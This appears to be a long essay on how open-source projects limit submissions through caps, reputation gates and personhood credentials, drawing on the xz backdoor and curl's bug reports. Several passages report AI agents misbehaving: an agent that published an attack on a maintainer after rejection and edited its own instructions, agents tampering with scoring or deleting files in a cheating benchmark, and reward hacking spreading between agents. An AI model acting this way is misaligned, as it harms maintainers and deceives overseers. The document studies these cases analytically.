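### What a cap cannot do against many accounts

Reviewers want to limit how much each person submits, but a cap applies to each account. If a project allows two open pull requests per account, someone with 50 accounts can open 100. The cap then works only as a charge for submitting more, and the size of that charge depends on how much it costs to create an account.

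Suppose an account costs *c* to create and allows *k* submissions a month. A sender who exceeds that limit by opening more accounts pays *c*/*k* for each additional submission if the accounts last one month, and *c*/(*km*) if they last *m* months. For example, if an account costs 1 and allows two submissions a month, each additional submission costs 0.50 if the accounts last one month and about 0.04 if they last a year. Either cost would do little to deter a bounty seeker who expects to gain 2 from each report.

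Lowering the cap from two to one doubles the cost of evasion, but it also halves what an honest sender may submit. A project can deter the bounty seeker without lowering the cap by making accounts harder to create or quicker to lose. If reviewers close an account after its first bad submission, the sender has to pay for a new one nearly every time. The scheme would then be unprofitable if an account cost more than 2.

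AI agents make evasion easier because one person can direct many of them, each writing in a different style under its own name. Maintainers who see 50 accounts with two pull requests each may be unable to tell whether the accounts belong to 50 newcomers or one person. If they belong to 50 newcomers, tightening the cap would restrict all of them.

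## Can a track record still be trusted?

A person who runs 50 accounts can evade a cap, and also get past a reputation gate if the accounts have convincing histories. AI can't give anyone a record of patches merged two years ago, but anyone can start a new record today and use AI for most of the work. In two years, that record may look much like the old ones.

### Records built for abuse

The best-known case involves xz Utils, a data-compression tool included in nearly every Linux system, and predates the flood of AI submissions. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches to the tool's maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022 other accounts with almost no history complained on the project's mailing list that updates were too slow, and pressed Collin to accept help. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

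In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through the remote-login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in late March after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual.

Jia Tan's record would have satisfied most reputation gates. The threat of losing it was no deterrent, because Jia Tan apparently wanted good standing only for one attack. Such attacks have probably been rare partly because they take so much skilled work. Suppose success is worth 1,000 hours of work to an attacker who has a 10% chance of achieving it, so that an attempt is worth 100 hours. If building the record takes 200 hours, the attack isn't worth attempting. If AI cuts that to 20 hours, the attack becomes worthwhile, and the attacker can try several projects at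 once.

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* quotes a Reddit user who claims that people are already building realistic GitHub profiles for this kind of attack, but this is not a documented case.

The risk to a project depends on what a good track record allows a contributor to do. Jia Tan was given the authority to publish software because of a good record. If a record only moves a pull request up the queue, a reviewer still examines the code, so a false record does less harm.

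### Many accounts, one sender

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) considers networks whose members know each other only through messages. In such a network, one participant can pretend to be many independent members. The paper shows that only a central authority that certifies identities can rule this out, unless we make unrealistic assumptions about everyone's computing resources. GitHub's terms allow each person one free account, but opening another takes little more than a second email address.

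People already use fake accounts on GitHub in bulk. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, a study by Hao He and colleagues first posted in 2024, searched for coordinated groups among the accounts that had starred projects (a star is GitHub's equivalent of a like). It found about six million suspected fake stars from 2019 to 2024, with a surge in the final year. Many of them promoted short-lived projects that contained malware.

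Stars measure a project's popularity and are easier to buy than a history of merged work. But someone with several accounts can fake that history by setting up projects and merging their own pull requests under different names. A gate would accept this history if it counts merged work anywhere on GitHub, but not if it counts only work in projects the maintainers know. The accounts in the study were easier to spot because they did little besides starring, but AI agents could give each account a plausible history of code and conversation.

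### Padding for a CV

Some people build records to impress employers. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) calls open-source contributions "a kind of currency" because recruiters look at GitHub profiles. Neil maintains an open-source project that received three pull requests from an account with almost no activity since late 2018. Each corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. Anthropic's Claude had made the corrections and signed them off on the account owner's behalf. The corrections were right, but Neil decided that the pull requests had little to do with improving the project and closed all three.

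Neil could only guess at the motive, and the owner may have been returning to programming. The account was at least seven years old, so it would have passed any age test. If Neil had merged the changes, the account would also have had three merged pull requests, which some gates would count in its favour.

Three such merges would be very weak evidence that a sender is careful. Suppose one sender in 20 is careful, and maintainers accept 95% of careful senders' typo corrections and 90% of careless senders', because AI does the work for both. Three accepted corrections raise the chance that the sender is careful from 5% to 5.8%. In the earlier example of security reports, two valid reports out of four raised that chance to 57%, because careless senders rarely did that well.

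Neil sees the same pattern in security reports. People who report a flaw traditionally get public credit when a project issues a CVE, an official notice of the flaw. The project now sometimes declines to issue one for a minor flaw, which removes an easy reward but also gives honest reporters less public credit.

Track records still had value at the end of 2025. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* compared merge rates that year at 294 popular projects with a forecast based on the two previous years. The rate for repeat contributors was 3.45% below the forecast, while the rate for one-time contributors was 18.18% below, so the gap between them widened. But the figures would look the same if maintainers had simply become warier of strangers, and the data end before many of today's agents arrived.

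### Unread work under a trusted name

Even an honest record describes how someone used to work. In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica published quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, that he had never written. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the site took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. He says they came from the site's senior AI reporter, who presumably knew that AI tools can invent quotations.

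Researchers make the same mistake. In January 2026, GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, reported finding about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Those papers were about 1% of the ones it scanned, and all had passed peer review. An invented reference suggests no author checked the reference list, though it doesn't make the paper's results wrong.

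Fear of losing a reputation may do little to make senders read AI-written reports before submitting them. Suppose a sender's good standing is worth 9, they would lose all of it if reviewers caught a serious error, and reading a report properly takes effort worth 0.5. If the report has a 5% chance of containing such an error, and reviewers catch half of them, the sender can expect to lose only about 0.2 by not reading it (0.05 × 0.5 × 9), which is less than the effort saved. A careful person might still read it out of conscience.

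Better AI strengthens the temptation to submit work unread, because fewer errors mean a smaller expected loss. It also makes unread work less harmful. If 95% of the reports a trusted sender submits without reading are right, a maintainer may be happy to keep receiving them. But the maintainer can no longer tell from the sender's old record whether the figure is 95% or 20%.

### What cheap records do to deterrence

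In the earlier repeated-game example, a sender gained 6 from abuse but lost good standing worth 9 if reviewers caught them. That calculation assumed that the sender could never regain their standing.

Suppose instead that the sender can build a new record under another name, with effort *e*, and go *T* weeks without standing. With the weekly value of standing (*v*) still at 1 and the chance of needing it the following week (*δ*) still at 90%, abuse costs the sender

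*e* + *δv*(1 − *δ*ᵀ)/(1 − *δ*),

or 9 if that is less, since the sender can always give up. The table uses invented figures for the effort and the wait.

| | Effort of a new record | Weeks without standing | Loss if caught | Does a gain of 6 tempt the sender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second chance | – | – | 9 | No |
| Sender does the work by hand | 5 | 4 | 8.1 | No |
| AI does the work | 0.5 | 4 | 3.6 | Yes |
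| AI has already prepared a spare account | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

AI makes a track record easier to build but can't shorten a waiting period, so a project could rely on time alone. An 11-week wait would impose a loss of 6.2 on a new sender, enough to deter the abuse even if the work took no effort. However, honest newcomers would also have to wait, while someone with spare accounts could age them all at once and avoid a new wait for each one.

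### Whether vouching helps

A project could require an existing member to vouch for each new account. Spare accounts are then useless until someone vouches for them, so security depends on how often members make mistakes and how far each mistake spreads.

Suppose 20 projects share their Vouch lists, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly vouching for a particular bad sender who approaches all of them. If a vouch from any one project gives access to all 20, the sender has an 18% chance of getting into all of them, compared with a 1% chance of getting into any given project if the lists weren't shared. Requiring vouches from two projects cuts the 18% to 1.7%.

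This assumes the projects judge independently. If the second maintainer vouches because the first one did, the extra vouch adds almost nothing. In the xz case, the accounts that pressed Collin to accept help looked like separate users, but many people who have studied the case suspect the attacker ran them.

Networks can also limit how much trust passes through each member. Raph Levien designed such a system for Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in 1999. Fake accounts could vouch for one another freely, but trust reached them only through real members who had mistakenly vouched for a fake. The number of fakes that got in therefore depended on the number of these mistakes, however many fakes existed. The design works well if mistakes are rare, but AI agents could make them more common by holding friendly, knowledgeable conversations with hundreds of members at once.

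### Whose record does an AI agent have?

The article with the invented quotations was about an AI agent that had tried to contribute to matplotlib. As Willison recounts, in February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request for a small speed improvement, in response to an issue labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed it. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

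matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. Shambaugh explains that the maintainers had also set this task aside for novice programmers, and had spent longer describing it than the change itself would have taken. They later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to merge anyway.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. In a statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and had supervised it with replies of five to ten words. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an AI.

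A reviewer who wanted to check this sender's record could have looked for any of four:

- **The account's.** This was public, but the operator could have abandoned the account at any time.
- **The operator's.** Nobody knew who the operator was, even after they came forward.
- **The model's.** The operator switched between several models, so a good result from one might have revealed nothing about the next.
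- **The developer's.** The models came from several companies, and the operator said that none of them could see everything the agent did.

The agent also followed a file of instructions that described its personality, and it could edit this file. The operator did not know when lines such as "Don't stand down" were added. The agent's behaviour could therefore have changed while the account, operator and model stayed the same.

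A reviewer trying to predict whether the next submission will be valid would ideally know the record of the combination of model, instructions and operator that produced it. Reputation can deter abuse only if someone would suffer from losing it. That can only be the operator, because blocking an account doesn't harm the software, and an anonymous operator has little to lose.

### What agents' merge rates reveal

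Maintainers already seem to take agents' records into account. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts by six coding agents to make open-source software run faster. Maintainers merged 57% of the attempts they closed. That share rose from 31–37% to 70% as the agent's record in the project improved, whereas including tests made no detectable difference.

These records are less informative than they look. When Qi and colleagues ran 30 of the merged changes, 18 met their standard for delivering the promised speedup, 3 improved speed by less than promised, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In one typical exchange, the agent Devin claimed to have cut a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. A maintainer merged the change after 1.1 hours, and no one reported repeating the measurement. The sample is small, and speed is harder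 to check than most things, but each unverified merge improves the agent's record and makes the next merge more likely.

Some track records may contain hardly any human judgement. Duma and colleagues found no human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests (cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, 2026).

A person's record can also be a poor guide to what their agent produces. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites research by Watanabe and colleagues, who found that maintainers merged pull requests made with Claude Code less often than those the same people wrote themselves in the same projects.

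Reviewers may not know whether a person or an AI agent wrote a submission. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) analysed 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed server and network configuration. After setting aside routine automation, they found traces of AI agents in 12.3% of the pull requests that had looked human. The true share is probably higher, since people can remove the traces.

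Maintainers merged 87.4% of these undisclosed agent pull requests and 78.9% of human ones. Within the same project, however, the merge rate for agents was 4 percentage points lower than for humans. The agents' overall rate is higher because people used them more in projects that merge most pull requests. An agent's merge rate therefore partly reflects where people use it, so it is risky to assume the same rate would hold in a stricter project.

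### New versions and new tasks

An agent's track record also depends on the tasks it was given. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average acceptance rates of 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. Across agents, maintainers accepted documentation and other maintenance work more often than new features and bug fixes. An agent could therefore earn a good record on documentation and then submit features, which maintainers would accept much less often.

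Records also go out of date when developers release new models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a file that another team was still using.

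| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A developer's name is somewhat informative, since OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. But cheating rates among Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor. A maintainer who judged Google's or Anthropic's new model by its old one would have been badly wrong. A future release could equally cheat more than its predecessor.

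The exact figures are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read. None of these tests measures the quality of pull requests, so a low cheating rate doesn't mean an agent's code is worth reading.

Maintainers could build their own record for an agent, but this takes time. An agent that cheats in 4.1% of tasks has a 43% chance of completing 20 without cheating, and one that cheats in 14.1% has a 5% chance. Twenty clean results would help to tell the two apart if someone had checked all 20 thoroughly and the operator had not changed the model in the meantime.

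Agents can also change their behaviour without a new model. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% did if that cheat had been accepted. The habit carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

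Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected, so rejecting the cheats offered little protection. Pull requests on GitHub usually stay visible after a maintainer closes them. If agents in real projects behave as they did in these experiments, an agent with a clean record could start cheating after reading a project's history.

### Tying submissions to a person

Many projects want a human to answer for each submission, whoever or whatever wrote it. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* notes that the Linux kernel requires a person to sign off on AI-assisted contributions and mark them with an "Assisted-by" tag. This shows who is responsible if the person is honest about their identity. But a sign-off takes no effort, and Claude had added one for the owner of the account that sent Neil the typo corrections.

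A stricter approach would verify that each account belongs to a different person. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler and colleagues propose a way to do this without revealing who the person is:

1. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that someone is a real person and has not already received one of its credentials.
2. The person's device uses the credential to prove to a website that its holder is human, without giving a name.
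3. The website sees a pseudonym, which stays the same each time that person uses the site. Other websites see different pseudonyms, so neither they nor the issuer can follow the person from site to site.

If GitHub allowed one account per credential, a blocked sender could not return under another name. In the table above, the loss from abuse would go back up to 9. Caps would also work as intended, because 50 accounts would mean 50 people. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use their credentials to show that an AI agent is acting for them, which would give the agent's operator something to lose without making their identity public.

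The strongest practical objection is that people could sell or rent out their credentials. Someone who never writes software might let a stranger use theirs for $50. That price would still stop a bounty seeker who expects to gain $2 from each report and loses the account after the first bad one, but not whoever was behind Jia Tan, who spent more than two years on a single attack. Someone could also collect several credentials if a website accepted more than one issuer.

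Credentials could exclude honest people too. Some have no identity documents, and others have good reason not to trust their government with a list of who may take part online. Adler and colleagues recognise these risks and suggest that having several issuers could limit the power of each, although that makes duplicate credentials easier to obtain.

The privacy protections also limit what reviewers can learn about a contributor, because each website sees a different pseudonym. A good record on HackerOne would not automatically help someone on GitHub, and a ban on one site would not carry over to the other. Requiring legal names would solve this, but many open-source contributors have worked under pseudonyms for years.

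Proof of personhood also doesn't show that anyone has read the submission. Ars Technica knew who wrote its article and still published the invented quotations in it.

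## Do reputation gates discard real findings?

Even if every track record were honest, a reputation gate would turn away some valid submissions, because people without a record sometimes send them. How many depends on how often unknown senders' submissions are valid, which maintainers have to guess when they set up the gate. The experience of curl, the data-transfer tool, suggests that the guess can become outdated within months.

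### One real flaw in 20 or 30 reports

curl runs inside phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, estimates that there are up to 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project paid bounties for security flaws, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine ones, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

Stenberg recalled in a talk that about one in six reports to curl used to describe a real vulnerability (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). By early 2026, when he gave the talk, it was one in 20 or 30. One report from May 2025 included fake output from a debugging tool, describing a function that did not exist in curl.

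By mid-2025, about 5% of the security reports curl had received that year had proved genuine. Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, or 30 to 240 person-hours per real vulnerability.

Stenberg tried several remedies before ending the bounty. He added a question about AI use to the submission form. Reporters answered it honestly three or four times, then stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public worked a little better, but not well enough. He also considered a refundable fee, which he thought hostile for a project that tries to be open to everyone.

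### Did curl use a reputation gate?

curl does not appear to have chosen one. In August 2025 a contributor to its mailing list suggested considering only reports from people with a positive reputation on HackerOne, the platform curl used. Stenberg (2025), in *A future off HackerOne?*, replied that a minimum reputation would be a good thing to try, but that HackerOne had no such setting. He thought it disrespectful to let people submit a report and then close it because of their score.

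Stenberg's reply is hard to reconcile with HackerOne's current documentation, which gives a default minimum Signal of 0.0. Curl's programme may have lacked the option, or Stenberg may have meant reputation points, which are a separate score. Even if the default applied to curl, it would have done little against people who kept opening new accounts, since each new account gets trial reports.

By February 2026 Stenberg expected to need more than bans. In *curl security moves again* (2026) he asked for limits based on account age and submission rate, and suspected that curl would eventually have to consider reporters' past behavior, including in other projects. He was becoming more open to a reputation gate shortly before the reports improved.

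### The reports get better

curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub. Far fewer arrived that month. GitHub's system turned out to lack features the team needed, such as a way to publish invalid reports, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying.

*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that slop was no longer a problem for curl by late April. The team was confirming 15–16% of reports, at least as large a share as in 2024 and three times the share in 2025. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, so curl was receiving roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities.

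For much of 2026, another 43% or so of reports described what curl's team considered "just a bug", a real fault that didn't affect security. More than half of all reports therefore identified something worth fixing.

The bounty ended while AI models were improving rapidly, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. When someone on social media asked what curl had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed".

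The figures mostly support him. If ending the bounty had only driven away people with nothing to report, the number of reports would have had to fall from, say, 100, with 5 valid, to about 32 for the valid share to reach 15.5%. Instead, the number of reports doubled. More than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, and curl's bounty could hardly have affected them. But they were answering an informal poll, which produced no comparable figures for the kernel or Firefox. Ending the bounty may still have helped curl by removing the reward for a lucky guess.

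### Overwhelmed by good reports

On 14 May curl received 18 security reports within 24 hours, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026. That spring it averaged more than one a day. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his time on these reports and was worried about his teammates' health. Halfway through the release cycle, the team had already confirmed a record 12 vulnerabilities.

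The team then stopped accepting reports from 1 July to 3 August. In *curl summer of bliss*, Stenberg (2026) made an exception for customers with paid support contracts. Anyone else with an emergency could buy a contract or wait until August. For that month, curl therefore did gate reports by sender, but based on payment rather than track record. Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from it, but thought it unlikely.

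On 15 September Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, reported the first flaw since 2023 that curl rated HIGH, the second-highest of its four severity levels. Under rare conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading data to it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. That release, on 14 October, came with notices for 24 vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 16 October 2026.

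Soon afterwards, about ten reports a day were arriving. From 26 October, curl asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub and kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hoped that outsiders would help assess and fix these minor flaws, and accepted that attackers would also learn of them before a fix was available. The project also limited each person to two open pull requests, whether or not they used AI (Stenberg, *Daniel's week* email, 24 October 2026).

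Neither of the October measures depends on a sender's record, and newcomers have since contributed a great deal. By late November, curl had merged code from more than 200 people in 2026, an annual record, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 21 November 2026. Only 14 people had made ten or more changes that year, and five of them were newcomers. Stenberg thinks the public reports gave newcomers more ways to get involved, and that many had help from AI.

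### Who sent the valid reports?

Stenberg writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that most reports to curl come from first-time reporters. He says many use pseudonyms, and that their age, experience and employer don't matter. But he is describing all reports, and curl does not appear to have published a breakdown of the valid ones. Newcomers could therefore send most of the reports but find only a minority of the real flaws.

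The curl project has measured one invited sender more closely than any other. After Tong's discovery, curl joined OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic searches important open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November, the service sent curl 45 findings. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five of them, or 11%, as vulnerabilities. The team judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

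So a well-known sender that had made a serious discovery had a lower confirmation rate than the average reporter that year. With only 45 findings, the difference could easily be chance, and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that curl could have found more vulnerabilities by reading this sender's reports first.

Tong's report also shows that different gates could treat the same person differently. A maintainer who looks at credentials would probably open a report from an Anthropic employee at once, but their employer would make no difference under a Signal threshold.

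### Stenberg's case against ignoring reports

In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg argues that a real vulnerability endangers users however it was found, and that pretending otherwise would betray them. He is replying to people who object to AI and tell him to ignore anything produced with it. curl has no general legal duty to fix flaws, but its reputation depends on doing so, and some of its developers have contracts to provide secure releases. Even minor flaws are hard to dismiss, because if curl refuses to issue a CVE for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body may issue one.

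The same reasoning applies to ignoring a report because of who sent it, since a flaw is just as dangerous when a stranger reports it. But this reasoning doesn't help a team that can't read every report decide which ones to skip. Stenberg's own team turned away almost everyone for a month.

Since then, curl has mostly saved time by judging the findings more strictly. The team now rejects more reports of flaws that require combinations of settings no real application is likely to use. In early December it also postponed another 25 findings from Anthropic's scanner, all labeled LOW, until after a release, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 5 December 2026.

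When reporters call their own finding minor, that label is more reliable than most of their claims. They gain from exaggerating, so a maintainer can discount the word "critical", but Stenberg considers it almost unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem.

### The running example with better strangers

In the running example of 200 weekly reports, the maintainers have time to review 40. Known senders submit 40 reports, of which 30% are valid, and unknown senders submit 160, of which 2.5% are valid. Suppose better AI tools raise the valid share of unknown senders' reports to 15% and nothing else changes. The evidence check in the table still passes 90% of valid reports.

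| | 2.5% of unknown senders' reports valid | 15% of unknown senders' reports valid |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws among the 200 reports | 16 | 36 |
| Found by reviewing 40 at random | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Found by reviewing only known senders | 12 | 12 |
| Missed by reviewing only known senders | 4 | 24 |
| Found if a check passes 10% of invalid reports | 14.4 | 26.6 |
| Found if a check passes 25% of invalid reports | 9.5 | 17.7 |
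| Found if a check passes 50% of invalid reports | 5.4 | 11.3 |

If the maintainers can only choose between the gate and random review, they should keep the gate, which finds 12 real flaws, compared with 7.2 for random review. But the gate now discards 24 of the 36 real flaws. A gate can be the best use of limited reviewing time and still discard most of the real flaws. In this example, it discards more than half of them once over 7.5% of unknown senders' reports are valid.

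The assumption that 15% of unknown senders' reports are valid is slightly high, because it makes 18% of all reports valid, compared with 15.5% at curl. To match curl's rate, about 12% of unknown senders' reports would have to be valid. The gate would then miss 19 of 31 real flaws.

An evidence check now has much more to find. With 36 valid reports and 164 invalid ones, a check that passes a fraction *f* of the invalid reports finds the same number of flaws as the gate when

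40 × 32.4/(32.4 + 164*f*) = 12.

This raises *f* from 0.18 to about 0.46, so a check can let through almost half of the invalid reports and still beat the gate. The share of valid reports it must pass to have any chance of beating the gate also falls, from 75% to a third.

But even 46% could be hard to achieve, judging by curl's figures. If 15.5% of reports describe vulnerabilities and 43% describe ordinary bugs, the bugs make up about half of the invalid reports. Stenberg finds that AI tools now often supply good demonstrations of a problem, with little effort from the reporter. A check that confirmed only that something goes wrong would therefore pass most of those bugs. If it passed all of them, the maintainers would find dozens of bugs worth fixing but only 11.2 vulnerabilities, slightly fewer than with the gate. For them to find more vulnerabilities than with the gate, the check would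 have to test whether an attacker gains anything.

### How much a lost report matters

Most of the real findings that a gate discarded at a project like curl would be minor flaws. In May, Stenberg noted that every vulnerability found in curl over the previous few years had been of LOW or MEDIUM severity. But if one real flaw in 24 were serious, the gate in the example would discard a serious one every week on average.

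Discarding a report doesn't always mean losing the finding, because someone else may report the same flaw. Stenberg thinks other people would probably have found many of the flaws in Anthropic's 45 reports, since so many people now have capable tools. In the running example, one report in five comes from a known sender. If five people independently report the same flaw, and each has a one-in-five chance of being known, there is a 67% chance that at least one report gets past the gate. However, attackers can use the same tools, and waiting for a known sender gives them more time.

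### Nobody learns what was in the unread reports

A project with a reputation gate cannot count the valid reports it never opens, because it learns whether a report is valid only by reading it. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Courts face the same problem when deciding on bail, because they learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if they release that defendant.

In both columns of the running example's table, the maintainers read 40 reports each week and confirm 12. From their records, the gate would look equally successful whether it discarded 4 real flaws or 24, so they would have no reason to reconsider it unless they set aside some time to read reports from unknown senders.

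curl could see its reports improve because it was still reading strangers' submissions. With only one report in 20 or 30 valid in January, a strict gate would have been easy to justify. By April it would have been turning away a much better set of reports, and the team might have continued to believe that strangers sent mostly slop. Node.js introduced its Signal threshold shortly before curl's reports improved, and appears to have published nothing that would reveal whether the reports it turns away have improved as well.

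A project may also discover that it wrongly discarded a report when an attacker exploits the flaw or the stranger who tried to report it publishes it. Appeals can help too. In February a reporter whose claim curl had dismissed asked Mitre, which helps run the CVE system, to overrule the project, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026. But only persistent people appeal, and in this case the team had read the report. None of these routes lets a project reliably estimate how many valid reports it is losing.

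### Rejected papers that became highly cited

Academic publishing offers a partial view of the real findings that gatekeeping discards, because authors can take a rejected paper to another journal. Siler, Lee and Bero followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *BMJ* and *The Lancet* (*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, 2015). The journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, most of them without peer review. Other journals eventually published 757 of the rejected papers (*Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance*, Physics Today, 2014).

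On average, the accepted papers received more citations than the rejected ones, so the editors and reviewers sorted papers fairly well. But some rejected papers received more citations than any of the 62 accepted papers, even though publication in a famous journal probably attracts citations by itself.

*B – Peer review effectiveness* (2016), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), summarizes a study suggesting that selection methods which raise the average quality of published work may also make journals more likely to reject unconventional or outstanding papers. The running example shows a similar pattern. When the maintainers read only submissions from known senders, the valid share of what they read rises from 18% to 30%, but they miss two-thirds of the real flaws.

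*Does peer review fail to spot outstanding research?*, a critique on a statistician's blog, objects that citations are a crude measure of groundbreaking research, since papers attract them for many reasons. It also argues that the study has no data to support the theory that journals reject papers for being groundbreaking. The authors may also have improved their papers after the first rejection, so the editors may have turned down weaker versions than the ones researchers later cited.

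The study is also only indirect evidence about reputation gates, because editors could read each manuscript before rejecting it, whereas a strict gate discards submissions unread. A gate might therefore make more mistakes than the editors did, but the study can't show how many more. It also provides no evidence about the value of the 189 rejected manuscripts that no other journal published.

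## Do reputation gates entrench those already known?

When a reputation gate turns away a valid submission from an unknown sender, the project loses a finding and the sender loses a chance to start a record, while known senders keep adding to theirs. Over time, the only people whose work gets read may be those who were already known when the gate was introduced.

### Why newcomers have to pay dues

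Some distrust of newcomers is hard to avoid wherever people can change their names freely. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved this for a simple game. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before, but a player can take a new name at any time. After each round, some players leave and an equal number of genuine newcomers replace them.

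The argument has four steps:

1. With permanent names, players can cooperate with every newcomer and punish anyone who cheated in the previous round. Cheating brings in 1 extra now and costs more than that later, so nobody does it on purpose.
2. With free new names, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape punishment. Treating newcomers well therefore rewards cheating.
3. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether if anyone ever cheats. This works on paper, but a single slip or one malicious player would end all cooperation.
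4. The remaining option is to make a new name worth less than an old one. Newcomers cooperate, and established players sometimes cheat them. Newcomers who put up with this become established players themselves.

In Friedman and Resnick's model, when few players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about half the time to deter anyone from cheating and returning under a new name. Being cheated turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, so starting over lowers a player's expected payoff by 1, which cancels the gain from cheating. They call this "paying your dues".

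The dues apply to honest newcomers too. If a share *α* of players is new in each round, the average player earns 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*) per round, compared with 1 under full cooperation. The loss is about 5% when a tenth of players are new and 11% when a fifth are. Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes. Any stable arrangement must make established players enough better off than newcomers that nobody wants to start over, and the least wasteful way to do that is to give established players what newcomers lose.

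Online newcomers already faced such dues in 2001. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer at once. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send their card first.

A reviewer who reads known senders first similarly favors them by making newcomers wait. But in the game, every newcomer can earn the standing of a known player in one round. Newcomers can't earn that standing if a project never reads their submissions. Researchers who report flaws to Node.js over Slack are in a similar position, since these reports may not raise their HackerOne score.

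### Identities that nobody can replace

An entry fee could replace dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating can exclude poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, so taking part is worth at most 10. Rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones, so a fee must reach 100 to offset what a rich player would gain by cheating. No poor player would join at that price.

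Their preferred remedy is a pseudonym that each person can get only once in each community. An intermediary issues it without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The person writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The intermediary checks that this person has not had a pseudonym before, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the signature onto the sheet.
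3. The person takes out the sheet and shows it to the community as proof.

Encryption software can do the same. Adler and colleagues' personhood credentials use a similar idea, and Ford and Strauss proposed handing out pseudonyms at in-person events, where it is hard for one person to pose as two.

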